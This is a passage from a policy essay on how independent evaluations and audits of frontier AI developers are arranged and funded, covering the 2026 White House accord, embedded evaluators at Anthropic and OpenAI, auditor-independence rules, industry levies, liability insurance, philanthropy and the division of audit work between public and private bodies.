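The most prominent commitment to outside audits in the United States is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed it. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the two-page document calls for four layers of protection: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external "auditor or evaluator", and an independent board committee that receives reports from the people in the other three layers.

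The accord created no new legal requirements. President Trump called it "morally binding" but announced no way to enforce it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Basu (2026) summarised the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the commitments as a start, so they may become stricter.

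In December the six companies agreed on dates. Stan lists these deadlines:

| What each company should do | By |
|---|---|
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Set up its own staff team to watch over model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safeguards | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum standards for those safeguards | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene independent directors to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

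The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies will also hire them a month before the companies' own minimum standards are due, so a developer may be tempted to ask its new auditor to help write those standards, and the auditor would then be assessing its own work.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, and stricter rules on who may audit would probably bring it business. But her description of the gap is accurate, and readers can check it against the accord, which is short.

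Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) also calls for rules, and its writer, Patrick Sullivan, has a similar commercial interest because he works for the audit firm A-LIGN. He argues that a credible market would protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. The argument suits an established auditor, but such undercutting did happen in Gujarat, where the going price was too low to pay for an honest audit. Desai and Sullivan's commercial interest gives more reason to doubt their preferred remedies, such as accreditation, than their diagnosis.

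#### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI have gone further than hiring an auditor for an occasional report. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six people from METR, the nonprofit evaluator, had access similar to Anthropic employees'. It compared them to the examiners whom bank regulators station inside large banks. OpenAI described its agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

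| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Assessors | Six METR staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Scope | Broad, with employee-like access | Agreed separately with each assessor |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Power to block or delay | Anthropic has no veto | OpenAI can request delays |

Anthropic's terms with METR look stronger on paper, particularly on scope, which matters because an assessor who has to agree on a question in advance may miss the most important problem. But Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish, so the METR arrangement isn't typical even of Anthropic.

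OpenAI's ability to ask for delays could matter more than its power to redact. A developer may need a few weeks to fix a security flaw before anyone describes it in public, and an assessor should agree to wait. But if the delay runs past the model's release, customers will have to decide whether to use the model before they can read the assessment. A fixed maximum delay, with an exception only for unrepaired security flaws, would solve most of this problem.

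Comparing METR's staff at Anthropic to bank examiners makes them sound more independent than they are. Banks do pay fees that support their supervisors, but the regulator employs the examiners and decides when they leave, whereas METR's staff are at Anthropic by invitation.

#### Taking no money from the developer

METR's policy has been not to accept payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits. Donors pay its staff. This makes METR much more financially independent than the auditors in Gujarat, since it doesn't lose a fee when it writes a harsh report.

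METR still depends on developers for access to unreleased models. Without that access, it would be much less useful to donors and less attractive to researchers. The "value of the client" in the formula above therefore isn't zero, even for an evaluator that charges nothing. The factories in Gujarat couldn't deny their auditors access, because the law required them to be audited. A legal right of access might do as much for METR's independence as refusing fees does.

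METR's reports show one way to handle this pressure. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The report opens with a statement that, except where METR notes otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but a developer that wanted to hide a damaging fact would need METR to make a false statement as well as agree to a redaction.

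METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* assesses part of a risk report by Anthropic. The evidence for it included five passages that the public couldn't see, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to mark the conclusions that rest on non-public evidence. This takes almost no effort, and other evaluators could easily do the same.

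Another of OpenAI's assessors, Goodfire, is a venture-backed company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main rivals, invested in it in 2025. That investment might make Goodfire too harsh on OpenAI, or it might have no effect, but a rule limited to payments from the client would not cover it.

Outside assessment remains mostly at the developer's discretion. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body set up by leading developers, says third-party assessments can complement a company's internal ones "where appropriate". Brundage and colleagues say that when developers share non-public information with assessors, they usually do so under individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Outsiders would often need to see that contract to judge whether an assessor was free to criticise the developer.

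### Rules to protect an auditor's independence

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, work under standard terms that prevent developers from shopping for a favourable auditor, and wait before moving between industry and audit jobs. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so some of them have a professional interest in the growth of outside auditing.

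The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of independent evaluators, has published AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum conditions for access, independence and transparency in third-party evaluations. The main safeguards under discussion, in AEF-1 and elsewhere, are disclosure, rules on owning shares, limits on revenue from one client, and rotation of auditors. Financial auditing already has rules of all these kinds, and so some experience of how they work in practice.

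Disclosure is the easiest safeguard, but it doesn't always happen. In November 2024, the research organisation Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI. OpenAI had paid for it and had access to most of the problems, but readers and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems learned this only in December, when OpenAI announced a record score. Epoch AI later said it should have been more open. The score may have been sound, but people had lost the chance to judge it with the relevant facts. Even when a developer's funding of a test is disclosed, readers don't know how far to discount the result.

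An auditor who owns shares in a client gains when a favorable report raises the client's value. A sensible rule on share ownership would cover those shares and, as the Goodfire example shows, the auditor's shares in the client's competitors and a developer's shares in the auditor.

Limiting how much of an auditor's revenue can come from one client is difficult when there are few potential clients. Under the international ethics code for accountants, extra safeguards apply when one listed company provides more than 15% of an audit firm's fees for two years in a row. An auditor that worked only for leading AI developers would need at least seven clients of equal size to stay below 15%, and only six companies signed the White House accord. Specialists would therefore almost inevitably exceed the limit, while large accountancy firms with thousands of other clients would easily meet it, so the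 rule might push work away from the people who understand AI best. A higher limit for small specialists, with more frequent re-checks of their work, would probably be better.

Rotation requires a developer to change its auditor every few years. An auditor who expects a successor to go through the same evidence has a reason to be careful. But in Gujarat, false reporting was widespread despite a three-year limit, presumably because factories could replace one lenient auditor with another. In AI, each new auditor also needs months to learn how the company works. Rotation makes most sense when someone other than the developer picks the successor.

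Waiting periods between jobs have a similar drawback. They are meant to address a real conflict, since a tester who hopes to join a developer next year may not want to annoy it. But most people who know how frontier models are built learned this at a frontier developer, including METR's founder, who used to work at OpenAI, so a long wait would exclude many of the best candidates from a small pool. A ban on auditing one's own former employer for a year or two would exclude fewer of them.

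The more ambitious proposals concern the quality of the audit itself. Brundage and colleagues suggest four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company, which they don't think is feasible yet. The levels would help readers who might otherwise assume that every audit is equally thorough. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to choose their own measures instead of confirming results on tests the company has picked, which would reduce the company influence over benchmarks seen in the platform audits.

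### Can reputation, licensing and competition do the job?

Defenders of the developer-pays model reply that auditors have good reason to protect their reputations because their business depends on trust. This argument has some merit. Even in Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found some evidence that auditors with a reputation for accuracy could charge more. The accountancy firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after fraud came to light at Enron, an energy company it audited. An auditor that approved an AI model shortly before a disaster could expect to collapse too.

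But an auditor's reputation suffers only after people discover the truth, which was too late for Enron's shareholders. With AI, people may never discover that an audit was lenient, because most models don't cause a disaster and nobody can be sure afterwards what a better test would have found. If a dangerous model had a one in 100 chance of causing a disaster, an auditor that missed the danger would keep its good name 99 times out of 100. Reputation should work better for claims that outsiders can test within weeks of a release, such as how hard a model's safeguards are to bypass.

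Competition could even make things worse. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, studied the growth of a third large agency, Fitch, in a market that Moody's and Standard & Poor's had dominated. As Fitch gained ground, the older agencies' ratings became more generous and worse at predicting defaults. More competitors give the client more chances to find a lenient one. This is a reason to be cautious about simply adding more AI auditors, though more of them would ease the staff shortage. Competition might raise standards if those who rely on the reports, such as insurers or large customers, chose the auditor. Duflo and colleagues argue that auditors have a stronger reason to protect their reputations in markets with few firms, but that American experience suggests even this isn't enough without a regulator.

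Licensing has a better record when it comes with inspection. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Going pro* (2025) describes existing AI assurance as fragmented and largely ad hoc, and examines the case for making it a profession. A licence by itself would mainly establish that an auditor is competent. Gujarat's auditors had certificates but no realistic fear that someone would check their work. Brundage and colleagues therefore recommend an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, the American body that inspects the auditors of listed companies.

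The accounting board inspects auditors but has left the client-pays model in place. Some foreign governments long refused to let its inspectors in. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) found that foreign auditors who were open to inspection were more likely than those who weren't to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. Clients paid both groups. The countries may have differed in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment, but it is a good reason to think that inspection can improve an audit even when the client pays for it.

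Auditors still fall short even when they are inspected. In 2023 the board's inspectors found that in 46% of the audits they reviewed, the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion on some point. The rate for all audits is probably lower, because the inspectors deliberately choose riskier ones, and a poorly supported opinion can still be correct. But financial auditors have had more than a century to develop their methods, and AI auditors are unlikely to do better in their first few years.

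An inspector for AI audits could use random re-checks, as in Gujarat. The developer would keep a frozen copy of the model that the auditor tested, and a second team would repeat a random fifth of the tests. If an auditor misreported five of 100 tests, the second team would have about a two in three chance of repeating at least one of those five. That is well above the 10% at which honesty became the auditor's better option in the earlier example, though the second team wouldn't recognise every false result. Repeating a fifth of the tests should add roughly a fifth to the cost of running them. Interviews and judgements about a company's culture are harder to repeat, so who chose the auditor matters more for those parts of an audit.

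## What other ways are there to pay for oversight?

Repeat tests cost money too, and a developer's payments to its own auditor are only one way to raise it. People who propose alternatives usually appeal to one of three principles of fairness:

- Those who cause a risk should pay to control it.
- Those who benefit from protection should pay for it.
- Those who can best afford to pay should do so.

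These principles divide the cost of the invented testing programme for five developers very differently. At its best size, the programme costs $52.8 million and the developers receive a fifth of the benefits. If those who cause the risk pay, the developers owe all $52.8 million, slightly more than the $49.3 million that the tests are worth to them. If those who benefit pay in proportion, the developers owe about $10.6 million and everyone else owes $42.2 million. Dividing the cost by ability to pay requires comparing the payers' finances, but it would generally move the cost from small developers to large ones, even if a small one had the most dangerous model.

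Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* defends making AI companies pay for the harm they cause, arguing that people take more risks when someone else bears the cost. This approach works well when a harm has one clear source, but it is harder to apply when a criminal misuses a model, because the criminal and the developer both contributed and only the developer is likely to pay. Charging the people who benefit from oversight would awkwardly make possible victims pay for protection from someone else's product. Charging them is more reasonable for basic research on testing, which people would need however careful the developers were.

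### General taxation

Legislators can give an oversight body a budget from ordinary tax revenue, as they do for the British and American institutes. The public then pays for oversight that benefits it, and richer people usually pay more. A developer that dislikes a finding can't respond by withholding a fee.

Government funding depends on politics. From the 1970s, the Office of Technology Assessment studied technical questions for the US Congress. By 1995 it had about 140 staff and cost about $20 million a year. A new majority in Congress then stopped funding it, and it closed. An AI institute could lose its funding the same way, particularly if its findings embarrassed a government that wanted its own country's developers to succeed.

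Budgets that cover several years help, though a later government can change them. Taxes also discourage some work and investment. Guidance from the White House budget office in 1992 put this extra cost at 25 cents per dollar raised. At that rate, an $84 million testing centre would cost the economy $105 million. A charge on developers would also discourage some activity, but part of that activity creates the risk. Taxation therefore makes most sense where there is nobody suitable to charge, as with open test methods or tests of a foreign developer's freely downloadable model.

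### Compulsory levies and fees

Governments already charge several industries for their own supervision. The amounts below are approximate.

| Body | Who pays | Charge |
|---|---|---|
| US Food and Drug Administration, medicines programme | Drug companies | $4.3m for a new application with clinical data in fiscal 2025, plus annual fees; together these cover two-thirds of the programme |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Reactor operators and other licence holders | $5m a year per power reactor, plus $300 per hour of staff time; over four-fifths of the budget |
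| US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency | National banks | Assessments that rise with a bank's assets; almost the whole budget of $1.2bn |
| US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board | Listed companies and securities brokers | Shares of a total that rise mainly with company size; budget of $400m in 2025 |
| European Commission, platform supervision | Very large online platforms and search engines | Fees that rise with user numbers; €54.8m in 2025 |

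The drug agency waives the fee for a small company's first application, and the accounting board charges only listed companies worth more than $75 million. The drug agency can collect fees only if Congress keeps its own contribution above a set level. This addresses the displacement problem described earlier by stopping Congress from replacing its own money with industry fees.

Unusually, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board gets most of its money from listed companies rather than from the auditors it inspects, so an audit firm can't threaten its income. The board is still exposed to politics because the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its budget. For 2026, the commission agreed to a cut of about 9%.

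#### The EU's fee on large platforms

The European fee now applies to an AI developer. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026). The fee pays for supervision under that law, not for testing advanced models under the EU's AI Act, but it is a useful example of how a levy works and what can go wrong.

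Each year the European Commission estimates what supervision will cost the following year. Under its fee rules, it divides the total by the number of services, then adjusts each share for the service's users in the EU. A provider's combined fees for all its services cannot exceed 0.05% of its worldwide net income in the previous year (European Commission, 2023). Meta expected to pay €11 million for 2024, according to Brussels Signal's *Meta and TikTok defeat European Commission in court on DSA fees* (2025). That was about a fifth of the total, and well below Meta's ceiling of almost $20 million.

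A company that makes a loss pays no fee, and profitable companies have to cover its share. According to PYMNTS's *EU Court Tells Commission to Redraft Digital Services Act Fee Rules* (2025), Meta and TikTok complained that basing the fee on users and profitability inflated what they paid. OpenAI has made heavy losses, so it may add to the Commission's work without contributing to the fees that fund it. Net income is therefore a poor basis for a levy on AI developers, some of which may spend more than they earn for years.

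In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that had set Meta's and TikTok's fees for 2023. The problem was procedural, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *Digital Services Act* (2025). The Commission had put its method for counting users in the individual fee decisions instead of in a delegated act, a more formal kind of rule. The court found nothing wrong with the duty to pay, and it kept the fees in force for up to 12 months after the judgments become final so that the Commission could correct the method.

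Both rulings were under appeal when the European Commission reported on its finances at the end of March 2026, so the 12 months had not begun. The Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) lists eleven pending cases about the fees, including challenges by Google, Amazon and Zalando. Some of the newer cases also dispute the use of profits from a provider's whole corporate group, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026). The lawsuits have made the Commission's income less certain, but every provider paid its 2025 fee on time.

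A levy can give an overseer a reliable budget, but the overseer still has to find staff. The Commission planned to spend €58.2 million on fee-funded supervision in 2025 but spent only €42.6 million, partly because it hired people later than expected. It will take the surplus into account when it estimates its costs for 2027.

#### Do regulators favour the companies that fund them?

A regulator that depends on an industry's fees might be lenient with the companies that pay most. The most direct evidence comes from American banking. In *Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, Kisin and Manela separated the effect of a bank's fees from the effect of its size by using points in the fee schedule where the rate on additional assets changes. They found that banks paying higher fees faced more lenient supervision and took more risk.

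The bank Washington Mutual, for example, provided between 12% and 15% of the income of its regulator, the Office of Thrift Supervision. A Senate investigation found that the regulator's examiners had identified more than 500 serious problems at the bank over five years, but that their superiors had done little about them. Banks could also switch regulators by changing their type of licence, as Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, did when it moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the regulator.

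Other evidence is less clear. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) studied banks that state and federal supervisors took turns examining. The federal supervisors, who didn't depend on these banks' examination fees, downgraded them almost twice as often. The study attributed the difference mainly to state supervisors' concern for the local economy and their smaller resources, rather than to fees. It found no support for the idea that supervisors were serving their own interests.

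Drug companies pay the drug agency under an agreement that includes deadlines for its reviews. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, found that drugs approved shortly before a deadline later had more safety problems than drugs approved at other times. The agency's staff disputed the data. Even if the finding is correct, it shows harm from rushed decisions, which a tax-funded agency with the same deadlines might also make.

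Faster reviews also save lives. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* that quicker access to medicines under the fee system saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs that later proved unsafe led to the loss of at most about 56,000 years.

Fees can influence a regulator, but the risk depends on the rules around them. It is greatest when the regulator needs one company's money and that company can switch to another regulator. A law can prevent switching by creating one regulator that every developer must pay. It can also set the regulator's total budget before dividing the bill, so that if one company leaves the market or shrinks, the others pay more and the regulator's income doesn't fall.

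#### A levy on AI developers

Suppose the United States wanted a levy to raise the $84 million a year that IFP says a full testing centre needs. New York's RAISE Act, a state law on advanced AI, has thresholds that could identify the payers. Its heaviest duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million, as Wiley Rein's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The levy could be a percentage of AI revenue above that amount:

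levy = rate × (AI revenue − $500 million)

A levy for 2026 could use revenue from the end of 2025, when OpenAI was taking in money at a rate of about $20 billion a year and Anthropic at about $9 billion. The two smaller developers in the table are invented.

| Developer | Annual AI revenue | Revenue above $500m | Levy at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $20bn | $19.5bn | $58.5m |
| Anthropic | $9bn | $8.5bn | $25.5m |
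| Medium-sized developer | $600m | $100m | $0.3m |
| Start-up | $100m | None | Nothing |

A levy on AI revenue would raise the required $84 million from OpenAI and Anthropic alone. AI revenue has grown rapidly, so a levy on 2026 revenue could raise the same amount at a much lower rate than one on earlier revenue. But OpenAI would supply about 70% of the two companies' payments, a far larger share than Washington Mutual provided to its regulator. The budget would therefore need protection from the influence of a single payer.

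Google and Meta should pay too, but they don't publish all their AI revenue separately. A levy on all the revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, would raise about $1.2 billion, mostly from businesses such as search advertising. A law would have to define AI revenue, and judging by the European cases, companies would probably dispute the definition in court.

Charging only for revenue above the threshold protects growing companies. A developer with $501 million in revenue would owe $3,000. If the levy covered all of its revenue, the developer would owe $1.5 million and might find a way to report slightly less revenue, since a rival with $499 million would owe nothing. But a start-up with a dangerous model pays nothing, even though its model may cost as much to test as a large developer's. The overseer could charge such start-ups by the hour, as the nuclear regulator does, with a discount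 for small companies.

Developers would probably pass some of the levy on to customers. In a competitive market, the share they pass on is

supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

where each elasticity is the percentage by which quantity responds to a 1% change in price. If supply has an elasticity of 3 and demand has an elasticity of 1, customers bear three-quarters of the levy. A $20 monthly subscription would then rise by about 4.5 cents. Leading AI developers have only a few large competitors, so the share could be higher or lower, but even if customers paid the whole levy, the rise would be about 6 cents. It is hard to believe that a charge of this size would hold back the use of AI.

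A levy on revenue doesn't reward safety, however, because a careful developer and a careless one with the same sales pay the same amount. Charging more when testers find a serious flaw would change that, but it would also give developers a reason to hide flaws.

### A pooled fund

Developers could also contribute to a fund without waiting for a law. In Tech Policy Press, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie propose that each leading company give 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. An independent nonprofit would manage the money, choose the assessors and pay them. It would also give assessors a protected way to report interference by a developer.

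They estimate that the charge would raise about $10 million to $50 million, because leading companies' capital spending ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion. But that is the amount each company would contribute: 0.05% of $19 billion is $9.5 million, and 0.05% of $100 billion is $50 million. Six companies in this range would provide between $57 million and $300 million a year, which is more than the estimate.

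Capital spending is a doubtful basis for the charge, though. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing power, so part of the spending on the data centres they use appears in the owners' accounts. A cloud provider might therefore pay for the oversight of its customers' models. Charging developers for all the computing they use, whether rented or owned, would fix most of this problem.

Koivula and Tlaie cite the German inspection organisation TÜV as a precedent. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. But a boiler explosion wrecks the boiler owner's building, so those entrepreneurs had a strong reason to pay for inspections. An AI developer has less reason to pay to prevent harm to strangers, and may prefer to let its rivals pay.

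A law could require developers to contribute to the fund, which would make their contributions a levy that a nonprofit spends. This might suit a country whose government lacks technical staff. The nonprofit's board would still need watching, because developers who controlled it would be choosing their own auditors as a group. The fund should also pay for random re-checks, like those in Gujarat.

### Compulsory liability insurance

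A government could require AI developers to carry insurance for harm they cause to other people. Most of a premium pays for claims and administration, but the insurer can also use some of it to inspect its customers, and has a reason to, because preventing accidents saves it money. The Institute for Law & AI's *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* favours this over independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that a government would license to check developers. Under the leading proposals, a developer would choose and pay its own verifier. The developer is an insurer's customer too, but the insurer has to pay out if a danger it overlooked causes harm.

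An insurer may also buy oversight that no single developer would buy. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives the example of fire insurance. A fire-resistant house also protects the houses around it. An individual owner ignores that benefit, but a company that insures the whole neighbourhood gains from it. Suppose a safety study costs $10 million and would save each of five developers $3 million in claims. No developer would pay for it alone, but one insurer covering all five would save $15 million in claims.

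Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), wants developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its customers control. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) suggests that developers might form one if the law made them share liability for one another's disasters. Many large American law firms formed mutuals despite competing with each other.

American nuclear operators have a version of this system. They must buy $500 million of liability cover for each site, and they share losses above that amount, up to about $16 billion in total. Trout reports that in the 1970s insurers expected one serious incident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation, which proved roughly right, whereas a government report had estimated one in every 20,000 years. Serious safety incidents have since fallen by more than 90%, but insurers were responsible for only part of that decline, because federal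 inspectors were visiting the same plants.

#### Why insurers are withdrawing from AI

State regulators in the US have approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from business policies, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Some specialist insurers still offer AI cover, but usually for no more than $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million in cover. For comparison, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one copyright case.

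Insurers worry about losses that happen at the same time. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. If their accidents are unrelated, claims average $10 million a year and rarely exceed $20 million. If the companies all use the same AI model and a single defect would affect them all, claims still average $10 million, but there is a 1% chance that they total $1 billion. The insurer then needs about fifty times as much money in reserve to be equally safe.

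Insurers also know little about how their customers use AI. An insurer that can't tell careful customers from careless ones has to charge them similar premiums, which gives neither group much reason to improve. The typical size of a loss is uncertain too. The cases CSIS lists range from a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot, which cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, to Anthropic's settlement.

Insurance against cyberattacks is a discouraging precedent. Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, whose work CSIS cites, concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of coverage and did little to improve security. CSIS replies that the insurers lacked shared incident data and good ways to inspect their customers. Trout adds that insurers have recently begun to scan customers' systems continuously and to require certain protections. The reply is fair, but it means AI insurers would need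 good testing and incident data before they could impose much discipline on their customers.

The limit on a policy also restricts how much oversight an insurer will pay for. Suppose a model has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. Society loses $1 billion a year on average. An insurer whose policy pays at most $300 million loses only $300,000 a year on average, so it has no financial reason to spend more than that each year to remove the danger. Insurance should therefore produce more oversight of ordinary accidents than of catastrophes.

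#### A government backstop

Governments sometimes promise to cover losses that private insurers can't afford. The United States did this for nuclear accidents in 1957 and for terrorism in 2002, after the attacks of 11 September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion and many stopped covering terrorism. Britain set up its terrorism scheme, Pool Re, in 1993 after bombings in London.

A free government guarantee would subsidise dangerous behaviour. Trout (2024) therefore proposed a compulsory programme in which developers would pay the government according to the risk they create, and some of the money would fund safety research. This resembles a levy, except that safer developers would pay less. The government would need skilled evaluators to set the fees, because otherwise the differences between them would be little more than guesswork.

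Private investors could take some of the risk. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds, which regulators could make a condition of a developer's licence. Investors would set aside money and receive regular payments from the developer, but lose the money if a defined disaster occurred. The price of the bonds would give the public an estimate of the danger, though that estimate would be no better than the investors' information.

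The nuclear model would need changes before it could work for AI. CSIS points out that a nuclear accident happens at one known site, whereas a fault in an AI model could hurt thousands of unrelated businesses at once. That would make it harder to decide when the guarantee applied and how much each company should pay first. No compensation scheme would help with human extinction, because nobody would be left to compensate.

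### Philanthropy

Donors can act faster than legislatures, and can support work that governments and developers would prefer to avoid. The AI Safety Fund, which the Frontier Model Forum announced in October 2023, began with more than $10 million from four developers and several philanthropists. It pays for research on evaluating and controlling advanced models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a nonprofit founded by Miles Brundage, develops standards for AI audits but doesn't carry out audits itself. Kahn (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by January towards a target of $13 million, which would fund 14 staff for two years. At that rate, the $7.5 million would last about 14 months.

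Relying on a few donors is risky. The FTX Future Fund had committed about $160 million to charitable projects, including work on AI safety, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed in November 2022. The fund's staff resigned and warned that it would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. Donors can also lose interest, and nobody votes on which risks they fund research on.

Some donors and investors have ties to AI developers. Jaan Tallinn, one of the AI Safety Fund's first philanthropic supporters, had led a large investment in Anthropic in 2021. AVERI's supporters include current and former employees of AI developers, but no executives. AIUC's investors include Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann, according to Fortune (2025).

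These ties aren't equally worrying. Mann's link to AVERI is indirect and gives little reason to doubt its work. AIUC has a more direct interest because it sells AI insurance and would benefit if audits became common. Employees who own shares in a developer might lose money if an audit went badly, although Brundage told Kahn that those who donated "would love to see more accountability".

AVERI names its main institutional funders, so readers can make this kind of judgement. A nonprofit can also seek multi-year grants, limit its dependence on any one donor, and keep all donors out of decisions about what to test. These measures would make donations more dependable, but they would still be small for an industry of this size. Philanthropy is most useful for starting organisations and trying out methods that a levy or a government could later pay for.

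### Comparing the options

A levy with a formula set in law is probably the best main source of money for regular testing of the largest developers. It charges the companies that create most of the risk without letting them choose their overseer, and it raises enough without much effect on prices. Taxes would still have to pay for work that no developer can fairly be charged for.

| Source | Who pays | Main weakness | What would help |
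|---|---|---|---|
| General taxation | The public | Politicians can cut the budget | Budgets lasting several years |
| Levy or fee | Developers, and partly their customers | The overseer may favour large payers | One regulator, with its total budget set before the bill is divided |
| Pooled fund | Participating developers | Companies can refuse to join or try to control the fund | Compulsory payments and an independent board |
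| Compulsory insurance | Developers, through premiums | Insurers can't price the risk well and limit their cover | Better testing and incident data |
| Government backstop | Developers if it charges fees, otherwise taxpayers | A free guarantee rewards risk-taking | Fees that rise with risk |
| Philanthropy | Donors | Money is limited and may come with conflicts of interest | More donors, longer grants and disclosure |

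## Who should carry out evaluations and audits?

A government that taxes AI developers to pay for testing can build its own institute to do the work, hire private auditors or give grants to universities. The choice should depend on the job, because different parts of oversight need different kinds of people.

A government institute has clear advantages in testing whether an unreleased model would help someone design a dangerous virus. The testers need the model with its safeguards switched off, biologists who also understand AI, secure computers, and perhaps classified information about what real attackers lack. The institute would waste its scarce experts on checking whether a developer's safety committee met as often as company policy requires, since an ordinary auditor could do that in a few days from the committee's minutes.

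Private organisations usually have the advantage in scale and speed because they can recruit staff without waiting for a legislature. For security, it is better to use few organisations, public or private, because protecting a model's secrets is a weakest-link task and each auditor that holds them gives thieves another target. Independence is harder to assess, because an evaluator that takes no money from developers may still answer to a minister who wants those developers to succeed.

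### How nine other industries divide the work

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing regimes, eight American and one European. The regimes cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, securities, large online platforms, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. For each regime, the paper records who develops the audit, collects the evidence and judges it. It also rates the conditions in each industry as low, medium or high, using rough measures such as specialists' salaries to estimate how rare their skills are and the number of news results to estimate public concern.

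Public bodies did more of the auditing where audits were "critical". An audit is critical if an accident could badly hurt outsiders, the risks are poorly understood, a company's claims are expensive to verify, and the evidence is sensitive. In aviation, government staff take a large part in all three steps of an audit. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the evidence, and the government supervises them.

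Stein and colleagues turned this pattern into three steps for deciding who should audit AI. The first is to ask how critical the audit is, because a critical one needs an auditor the developer hasn't chosen. The second is to ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. A large number of routine audits favours private firms. The third is to match the answers to one of four types of auditor:

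| Auditor | Independence | Staff and money | Skill | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public body | Subject to public scrutiny | Slow to change | Grows if the public cares about the issue | Legal powers and security clearances |
| Private auditor appointed by government | Has to do good work to be chosen again | Slowed by public tendering | Specialised | Depends on clearance |
| Private auditor chosen by the company | Tempted to be lenient to be chosen again | Flexible | Specialised | Depends on clearance |
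| The company's own staff | Serves the company's interests | Available at once | Knows the product best | Full |

These types are idealised. Stein and colleagues warn that many government-appointed auditors have conflicts of interest, for example because they also sell consulting.

For AI, they recommend that public bodies take part directly in safety-critical tests that need deep access to a model, such as access to its internal workings or to a version with extra tools attached. Private auditors could handle most checks of a developer's governance and security, as well as standard tests that need only an ordinary user's access. The government would accredit these auditors and penalise poor work.

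Stein and colleagues estimate that the recommendation would require hundreds of public staff in a country like the United States, and that a single threat could occupy up to a dozen people. If a team of 12 spent a month on each of five threats, testing one model would take 60 person-months, or five people working for a year. At that rate, the American centre's thirty or so staff could test about six models a year if they did nothing else.

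#### How far to trust the comparison

The study is a good guide to how governments divide this work, but it didn't measure whether the audits were effective. A regime can look heavily public on paper while the company does many of the important checks. For example, the Federal Aviation Administration had delegated much of the work of certifying Boeing's 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees. Two of the aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people.

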